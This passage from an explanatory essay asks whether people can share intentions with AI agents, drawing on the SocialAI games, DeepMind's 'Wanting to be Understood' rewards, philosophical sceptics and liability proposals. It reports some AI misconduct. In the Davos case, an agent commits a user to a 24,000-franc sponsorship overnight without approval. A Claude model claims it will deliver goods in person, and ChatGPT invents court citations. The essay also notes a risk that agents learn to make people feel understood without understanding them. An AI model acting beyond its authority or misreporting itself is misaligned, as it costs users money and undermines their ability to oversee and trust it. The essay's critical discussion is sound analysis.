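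Helping the person understand the agent may be more useful. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a similar cooking game but trained a separate model to predict the agent's next moves and showed its predictions as arrows on the screen. Teams scored higher with these predictions, and people were more aware of what the agent was about to do. The two studies used different agents, so they don't show which kind of help matters more in general.

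### Tomasello's stages as tests for software

*The SocialAI school*, published in 2023 by Grgur Kovač and colleagues, turned several abilities in Tomasello's theory into small computer games. An agent moves around a grid and earns a reward by eating an apple, which it can usually reach only with the help of a scripted partner. Most of the agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and repeating those that earned rewards.

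In one game, the partner pointed to one of two objects, such as boxes or levers, and the agent had to use the right one to get the apple. After training, agents succeeded 95.2 percent of the time with five kinds of object. They had also learned to open a single door with no partner present. But when the partner pointed to one of two doors, they succeeded only 45.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They had learned how to respond when somebody points to a box or a lever without learning what pointing means.

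Another game was modelled on an experiment in which children, but not apes, learned a role in a joint task faster if they had already played the other role. One player had to push a marble across the room so that the other could push it into a machine that released an apple for each of them. Agents that had played the second role learned the first no faster than agents that had practised the same push alone. Among agents with no other training, those that had played the second role were slightly slower, probably because they had learned to wait for a partner.

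The agents also failed a test of joint attention. Their partner gave useful clues about where an apple was only after an opening exchange, such as making eye contact, and gave random clues at other times. The agents did not learn to tell the useful clues from the random ones well enough to find the apple reliably. In another game, they learned a long opening exchange better if they started with easier versions in which the partner did more of the work, much as parents do when they teach a child a game.

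Kovač and colleagues also gave language models a text version of a game in which a partner named the colour of the correct box. After five worked examples, GPT-4 succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. When the examples involved other objects instead of pairs of boxes, it succeeded in 11 of 20. The researchers suggest that it could not apply the clue to a new kind of object, but a difference of four trials is too small to show this. Models have also improved a lot since 2023, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

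In all these games, the agent's goal was to get an apple. Attending to the partner helped only if it led to the apple, so the games could not show whether an agent would share attention for its own sake.

### A motive turned into a reward

Kaplan and Hafner complained that Tomasello never says what the human motive to share experiences consists of, or how the brain recognises that an experience is shared. An engineer building a machine that learns from rewards can't leave this open, as a psychologist can, because the engineer has to specify exactly what triggers a reward.

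Fernando, Banarse and Osindero of Google DeepMind quote this complaint and try to answer it in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025). Earlier simulations had rewarded agents for being near each other, which assumes that something can already tell a partner from an object. The researchers wanted a reward that an agent could calculate from its own actions and sensations.

They simulated an experiment that psychologists had run with people. Two players each move a cursor around a circle and feel a buzz when it meets the other player's cursor, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other player at a constant distance. Contact between the two cursors is the only kind that both players feel. People manage to find each other and spend most of their time interacting.

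In the simulation, two agents could move left, move right or stay still. Fernando and colleagues compared several rewards:

1. **Curiosity.** This stands for the drive to understand. Each agent has a predictor that guesses, with confidence *p*, whether the next step will bring a buzz. The agent earns 1 − *p* if the guess is right and *p*ⁿ if it is wrong. With *n* = 4, for example, a guess made with 90 percent confidence earns 0.1 if right and 0.66 if wrong. The agent therefore gains most from being surprised when it was confident.
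2. **Imitation.** The agent earns a reward if it produces a pattern of buzzes by moving and then feels the same pattern while standing still, as if its partner had copied it. It also earns one for copying a pattern it has just felt.
3. **Influence.** The patterns no longer have to match, as long as one predicts the other. The agent gains if what it does predicts what it then feels, and if what it feels predicts what it then does. Fernando and colleagues call the second part "impressionability", since it rewards an agent for letting itself be influenced.
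4. **Anticipation.** The reward is the same as for influence, but each agent's actions lag two steps behind what it senses. To keep up with its partner, it has to anticipate, like someone who finishes a friend's sentence.

The influence reward uses a quantity called mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x)p(y))]

*X* is the earlier pattern and *Y* the later one, and the sum runs over all their combinations. The mutual information is zero if the patterns are unrelated, and one bit if there are two equally likely earlier patterns, each always followed by a different later one. The agents earned rewards for recent increases in mutual information.

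Curiosity alone did not make the agents prefer each other, because they could also find surprises in the fixed object and the shadow. With each of the other rewards, they spent more time with each other than with anything else. Imitation led to rigid, repetitive exchanges, while influence led to more varied ones. With the delay, the agents moved around the circle together, sometimes stopping and catching up.

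Fernando and colleagues then gave one agent a task that depended on the other. The first agent knew which half of the circle the second should be in, and gained a point for each step the second spent there. The second gained nothing from going there and did not cooperate without the influence reward. When that reward was added, the first agent learned to lead the second there by interacting with it. This worked less well without impressionability, even though removing impressionability in the original game had not changed how often the agents sought each other out. Rewarding an agent for being influenced makes it easier to manipulate as well as to cooperate with.

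The experiment does not produce joint attention, because each agent has its own fixed object that the other cannot feel, leaving them nothing to attend to together. Fernando and colleagues were modelling the face-to-face exchanges of early infancy, and each agent had learned to interact with only one partner. A follow-up, *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), describes the motive to share attention to a third thing as a greater challenge. It suggests rewarding agents for expressing their private states in a form people can decode.

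### Would it be the infant's motive?

The fact that engineers supply the reward is not an objection, because evolution presumably gave infants a motive to share by making certain exchanges rewarding, as Fernando and colleagues assume. The important question is whether the same things are rewarding for the machine and the infant.

The influence reward may be a reasonable model of what very young infants enjoy, since they become distressed when a caregiver's face suddenly goes blank or a video link delays her responses. But it does not fit what infants want when they point. Suppose an infant's mother looks at the cat whenever he points at the dog, and at the dog whenever he points at the cat. His pointing predicts her response perfectly, so the mutual information is as high as if she always looked at the right animal. The 12-month-olds in Liszkowski and colleagues' pointing experiment would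 presumably not have been satisfied with that. The imitation reward has a similar weakness, since a device that echoed every pattern would satisfy it.

This suggests a test in which an agent can point to several objects that it and its partner both perceive. One partner would attend to the right object, and another would respond just as reliably but to the wrong one. An agent with something like the infant's motive should stop pointing once the first partner has understood, but keep trying with the second, even when it has nothing else to gain. The objects and partners should be new to the agent, because the agents in the SocialAI games could follow a point only to familiar objects. The agent's training also must not have rewarded it for correcting misunderstandings, or the test would show only that it had learned to do so.

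Developers also need a way to measure whether a person and a machine have understood each other, and asking the person may not be reliable. In the kitchen study, people felt better understood by an agent that did not help them score any higher. A machine trained on such reports might therefore learn to make people feel understood without understanding them any better.

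## Whether a machine can share an intention with a person

Suppose Nadia, who works for a city council, is writing a report on flood defences with an AI agent, a language model that can search the web, edit files and keep notes between sessions. On Monday they agree that it will draft the history of floods while she writes the recommendations. It works overnight, and each morning she reads its drafts and changes some of them. By Friday the report is ready. Did they write it together, as Jack and Mary dance together, or did Nadia write it with an unusually capable tool?

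### What the agent would have to do

To have an intention in Bratman's sense, the agent would have to look for ways to finish the report, reject steps that get in the way, and keep going when a source turns out to be missing. Having a description of the task in its notes would not be enough. Agents already do much of this. It is harder to tell whether the agent aims to write the report with Nadia or only to get it written. If Nadia falls behind with her recommendations, an agent that wanted only a finished report would write them itself, while one that aimed to write it with her would ask what was holding her up, even if nobody had told it to leave her section alone.

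Nadia supplied the goal, but employees also take on their employers' goals. Strasser and Wilby (2023) see a deeper difference in *The AI-Stance*. They argue that a machine can be expert at choosing means to a fixed end but cannot compare or reconsider ends, because its designers or users supply them. An employee can decide that a report isn't worth writing. The agent might also object to writing it, for example because the council commissioned the same report last year. People could then dispute whether the agent had weighed the goal or had only applied another goal from its training.

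Responsiveness is the easiest requirement to meet. If Nadia decides on Wednesday to argue for restoring wetlands instead of raising walls, the agent should revise its history to fit and point out passages of hers that no longer do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability, accepts that agents adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of context. Yao still calls the result a "functional illusion" of shared activity, because current systems form no intentions about what "we" do and cannot take part in common knowledge. Yao gives little argument for these claims, and also treats Bratman's conditions as necessary, though Bratman claims only that they are sufficient. An agent that failed one of them might therefore still share an intention in some simpler way.

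Meshing plans is harder. Yao recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent's plan served his goal, but he would have rejected it. Nadia's agent would fail in the same way if it bought expensive rainfall data in her name. To mesh its plans with hers, it would have to look for such conflicts before acting, and ask her about costly or irreversible steps but not about minor details such as commas.

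Mutual awareness would require the agent to keep track of what Nadia has read and agreed to, and Nadia to know what the agent has done. If it suggests leaving out a flood and she doesn't reply, it should treat the matter as still open, whereas the assistants that Chen and colleagues tested often treated such matters as settled. Success at a joint task is poor evidence of mutual awareness. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that did not know of each other's existence had access to a store for their own notes, and some found and used a partner's intermediate result there. Claude Haiku 4.5 always left such a result, while Gemini 3.7 Flash never did in 100 test worlds, so joint success depended partly on whether a model tended to take notes. The paper rightly says that none of this establishes an intention to coordinate.

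Some philosophers think sharing an intention takes more than keeping track. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) adopts Sebastian Rödl's view that joint action requires "consciousness of consciousness". Each partner understands their own part, is aware that the other understands theirs, and recognises the other as a fellow subject. Zhang and Varshney hold that even a perfect model of Nadia's mind would not give the agent this, and that an agent that wasn't conscious could not meet the requirement however it behaved.

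On Gilbert's account of commitment, once Nadia and the agent have agreed to write the report, neither may drop it without the other's consent. The agent should therefore warn her before abandoning its section and ask to be released from the agreement. Researchers could adapt the comparison they used with three-year-olds, giving an agent the same work with and without an agreement and then offering it a reason to stop. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because developers can train an agent to apologise and ask permission. Parents train children to do this too, but children also show guilt when they have let a partner down. The agent's behaviour would be more convincing evidence of commitment if it extended to situations unlike those in its training.

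### The sceptical argument

Many sceptics would say that these tests miss the point, because a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have intentions. Two papers supply most of the argument, although neither is about shared intention. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that they are not autonomous agents. Together, the papers suggest this argument:

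1. Partners share an intention only if each of them has intentions.
2. Only something that can commit itself, or a living agent with something at stake, has intentions.
3. Language models cannot commit themselves, are not alive and have nothing at stake.
4. Therefore, no person can share an intention with a language model.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, though it does not rule out every kind of joint action. If Butterfill is right that some joint action requires only shared goals, the agent might act jointly with Nadia without sharing an intention with her.

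To support premise 2, Keshet first distinguishes two ways a state can be about something. When a person sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog", the thought means something to that person. A thermometer's display is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet argues that an agent can make a commitment only if it has states that mean something to the agent itself and can regard an action as its own and answer for it. A liar can answer for a lie, but a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure cannot answer for the harm in this way.

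This may be right about moral responsibility, but intentions seem to require less. A two-year-old can intend to build a tower years before anyone would hold her morally responsible for much.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a different argument for premise 2. They define an agent as something that sustains itself, gets its norms from what it needs to keep going, and initiates its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar qualifies, because it produces its own membrane and needs the sugar to survive. Norms can also come from maintaining a habit or an identity. A philosopher may struggle to get a sentence right because doing philosophy well is part of who she is. A language model does not meet the definition, because it does not maintain itself and its goals come from outside.

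Under this definition, Nadia has something at stake in the report and the agent does not. But a bacterium also meets the definition without intending anything in Bratman's sense, so having something at stake is not enough for an intention. Barandiaran and Almendros would need a further argument to show that an intention requires it. They acknowledge that it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents under theories that define the mind by how it processes information.

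Keshet bases premise 3 on how models produce text. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that random variation is not choice, and that models that write out their reasoning are still only selecting text statistically. The point about randomness is correct, but the case for machine intentions does not depend on randomness. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model only predicts text from the fact that developers first train it to do so.

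Shevlin (2026) similarly argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that explaining something at one level does not rule out explanations at other levels. For example, scientists can explain how people sense temperature by the purpose it serves, by how the body compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves involved. In the same way, a complete account of the calculations in a model would not show that it has no intentions.

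Some of what Barandiaran and Almendros write about models fits current agents poorly. They describe a system that responds passively to prompts and doesn't notice its mistakes unless asked, but Nadia's agent works through the night and checks its own drafts. They accept that additions such as memory and planning make a model more the source of its actions, but they deny that this gives it norms of its own. That part of their argument still holds, because nothing the agent needs depends on how the report turns out.

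Functionalists hold that a state is an intention if it plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that playing this role does not make the state meaningful *for the system*. Almost no experiment could refute this argument. Keshet's complaint about consistency is easier to test. In one conversation a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep promises, and in another a defense of breaking them, with no attempt to reconcile the two. If Nadia's agent changed its aims this easily between sessions, Bratman would also have reason to deny that it had intentions.

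### Do models have beliefs, desires and intentions?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) breaks this into two questions: whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could work out from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the activations for a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of stable dispositions.

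*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful way to describe what they do, but does not try to settle what would justify the word "belief". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, is more sceptical and finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It considers the argument that a model's words are about the world because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. It objects that even if the model does use such a mapping, it may not do so intentionally.

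A system may also be an agent without having desires. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin thinks desires require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system has learned. Most of these systems don't meet that requirement because their goals come from designers.

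Shevlin argues that belief, desire and intention are "shallow" concepts that people apply to stable patterns of behaviour without much regard for the mechanism behind them. Nausea is a "deep" concept because it refers to a particular bodily process. If we met aliens who had built a civilisation but felt nothing like hunger or pain, we would probably have to attribute beliefs and intentions to them to make sense of what they did. Models might likewise be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs and intentions to some degree and perhaps little else. But Shevlin sets aside the question of whether models' states are about anything, and Keshet disputes that they are.

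A model's statements about its intentions are weak evidence that it has them. Shevlin describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices. The model stated that it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A real intention has to guide what its owner does, and the model could not have done any of this because it had no body.

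The disagreement is therefore about what an intention is. Suppose some state of Nadia's agent keeps it working on the report, rules out conflicting steps, and lasts from one session to the next. For Bratman, an intention is largely a state that has these functions, so Nadia would have good reason to say the agent intends to finish the report. For Keshet, the agent would still lack an intention, however reliably it worked. Bratman's approach seems better suited to questions about acting together, because it explains what partners need from each other's intentions.

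### Infants, animals and the biological requirement

Strasser and Wilby object that philosophers set the standard for agency too high. Donald Davidson, for example, held that nobody can have a belief or desire in isolation, so to pour coffee intentionally, you must also believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids can be poured, and much else. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals can take part in joint actions without a rich network of beliefs. Davidson's view would also require a sudden leap, in both evolution and childhood, from having no intentions to having a whole system of them.

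This reply is stronger for infants than for animals. Strasser and Wilby's evidence includes the 2006 experiment in which toddlers tried to re-engage an adult and the three chimpanzees never did.

Infants and animals can't serve as counterexamples to the biological requirement, because they are alive. Searle held that mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion. Against this requirement, Strasser and Wilby argue instead that the way living beings meet the conditions for agency may not be the only way. That is a reasonable possibility, but it isn't evidence that machines meet the conditions in another way. The comparison with infants may also count against Keshet, if infants have intentions before they can answer for what they do. It doesn't count against Barandiaran and Almendros, because any newborn meets their standard.

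In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò (2025) argue that young children and animals have emotions that help them connect with others, and that machines lack such emotions. They would call machines non-social agents, which can act with a purpose but cannot enter into social relations. Emotion probably matters more to friendship than to a shared intention, since two colleagues who feel nothing for each other can write a report together. Their argument is stronger under Tomasello's theory, in which human sharing begins with infants exchanging emotions.

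### Quasi-social partners

If Nadia's agent is more than a tool but less than a colleague, it may need its own category. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) propose one for interactions that are neither mere tool use nor properly social. They suggest that future language models might be junior participants in "asymmetric" joint actions, in which the partners do not need the same abilities. They base this on joint actions between an adult and a small child, where the adult contributes most of the understanding.

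Strasser (2024) argues in the talk *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* that the junior partner must be an agent in a minimal sense, exchange social information, and be able to anticipate what the other will do next. Coordination also depends on a minimal sense of commitment, which can be just an expectation or a motivation. Strasser allows for cases where only one partner has this sense of commitment, and in the most minimal case that partner is the human.

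Nadia's agent could probably qualify, but that last concession makes the standard very low. People can feel committed to a diary or a vegetable garden without doing anything jointly with it. If only Nadia is committed, the work must be joint because the agent responds to her and can anticipate her. Her commitment would also not be a joint one in Gilbert's sense, because she could end it without the agent's agreement.

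Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, offer a finer classification based on whether the machine has a common goal with the person and whether people have anticipated everything it might do.

| Type of interaction | Common goal? | Has anyone anticipated all the machine's options? | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly | Trivial |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by the human | Yes | Weak |
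| Cooperation | Yes, set by the human | No | Weak |
| Social partnership | Can take any of these forms | Does not decide the matter | Strong |

A delivery robot that steers around a pedestrian is coordinating with her. An assembly robot that holds a part in a programmed position for a worker is collaborating. Nadia's agent cooperates with her, because she set the goal and nobody foresaw every step it would take. Social partnership depends instead on what the partners are, and Schmidt and Loidolt say that partners are generally equals. Greater autonomy alone would not make a machine such a partner.

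The classification is useful for describing what people and machines do, but a "common goal" requires less here than it does for Tomasello. Schmidt and Loidolt count even an electric toy car as an agent in a limited sense if its program makes it steer in certain ways. Nadia and her agent can therefore cooperate in Schmidt and Loidolt's sense whether or not they share an intention.

### Who answers for the report

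Suppose the agent invents a flood, Nadia doesn't notice, and the council builds a wall in the wrong place. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use such systems. That rules out blaming the agent but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among everyone else. California has passed a law that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence, which also leaves the division open.

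Yao proposes dividing liability according to where the joint plan broke down. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. If the system had presented these as decisions it had looked up, Yao would hold its developer partly liable. If it had told the lawyers to check the decisions and they hadn't, the lawyers would be mainly to blame. By the same reasoning, Nadia's share of the liability would depend on whether she could tell which floods came from a source.

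The Davos case was different because the user chose the goal and the agent chose the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods are generally not the client's responsibility. This helps explain why the user should not have to pay for everything the agent agrees to. But an agent, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued. Yao shifts the liability to the developer or the company that deployed the agent, on the grounds that it failed to limit what the agent could do. This may be good policy, but it does not follow from the rule about contractors.

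If an agent departs from anything the user asked for, Yao would free the user from all liability and hold the developer strictly liable. To prevent such failures, Yao would require agents to ask before taking high-risk steps, show how uncertain they are, check regularly that their work still serves the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. These rules would help Nadia's agent mesh its plans with hers and keep her aware of what it was doing, and they would be worth having even if the agent had no intentions.

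Strasser and Wilby would go further and assign machines some moral responsibility within a limited domain. They note that people may be too slow to intervene, or unable to predict what a machine will do, and may therefore deserve a smaller share. Strasser also warns that if we excuse people for this reason and exempt machines as mere tools, nobody may be responsible for the harm. But the responsibility taken off Nadia can go to the companies that built and sold the agent, rather than to the agent itself. The companies can pay compensation and change the design.

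### Wronging a machine, or being wronged by one

If Nadia and the agent had a joint commitment, the agent would wrong her by abandoning the report, and she could rebuke it. Strasser and Wilby observe that it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down in the middle of an important task, and that nobody knows how to punish one. The company that sold her the agent may still have wronged her, if it promised something the agent could not do.

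If Nadia can wrong the agent, she might do so in two separate ways, by breaking a joint commitment or by harming it. Breaking off the work without a word would wrong the agent only if the two had committed themselves to each other. She could harm the agent only if it had interests. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on one influential view, to harm a being is to frustrate its desires, though harm may also require something more, such as consciousness. If Butlin is right that most such systems lack desires, then most could not be harmed even if desires were enough.

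Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think only living systems can be conscious. Others point to missing features that engineers could add, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states.

Whether a machine shares intentions, whether it is conscious, and whether it can be wronged are therefore three separate questions. A mouse can suffer, and people can wrong it by hurting it, although it has never shared an intention with anyone. An agent might meet all of Bratman's conditions for shared intention without feeling anything. Rödl's account is an exception because it makes consciousness part of acting together, but even on that account, consciousness alone would not make someone a partner.

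### Mistaking a tool for a partner, or a partner for a tool

Schmidt and Loidolt warn that when we call something a "partner", we expect it to be trustworthy, respect agreements and do its part. Someone who expects this of an agent may stop checking its work. Nadia might assume the agent would have mentioned any doubts about the floods on its list, as a colleague would.

Nadia may also lose track of what she herself is doing. Zhang and Varshney describe an artist who cannot explain the shading in part of a drawing because an AI tool produced it. People often rely on others to know the reasons for what they do together, as a sailor relies on the captain to know why the ship is changing course. Zhang and Varshney argue that people can't rely on AI in this way because it has no understanding. But Nadia can still ask the agent for its reasons and check them against the sources. However, Millière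 and Buckner report evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct, so her trust should rest more on the sources than on the explanation.

Some people go further and believe that a system has feelings. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across 70 countries in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Users could treat a chatbot's personality as a role, like a character in a novel, but Shevlin doubts that many can keep this up with companion products designed to make them forget it is a role.

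Treating an agent as just a tool has its own risks. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they also criticise people who dismiss them as simple statistical machines, because that description hides what the models can do and how they change the people who use them. Someone who thinks of an agent as a typewriter will not expect it to negotiate a sponsorship overnight. And if a future system did have interests, people used to treating such systems as tools could harm it without noticing. Nadia can guard against the more immediate danger by limiting what her agent may spend, send or publish, without first deciding whether it is her partner.
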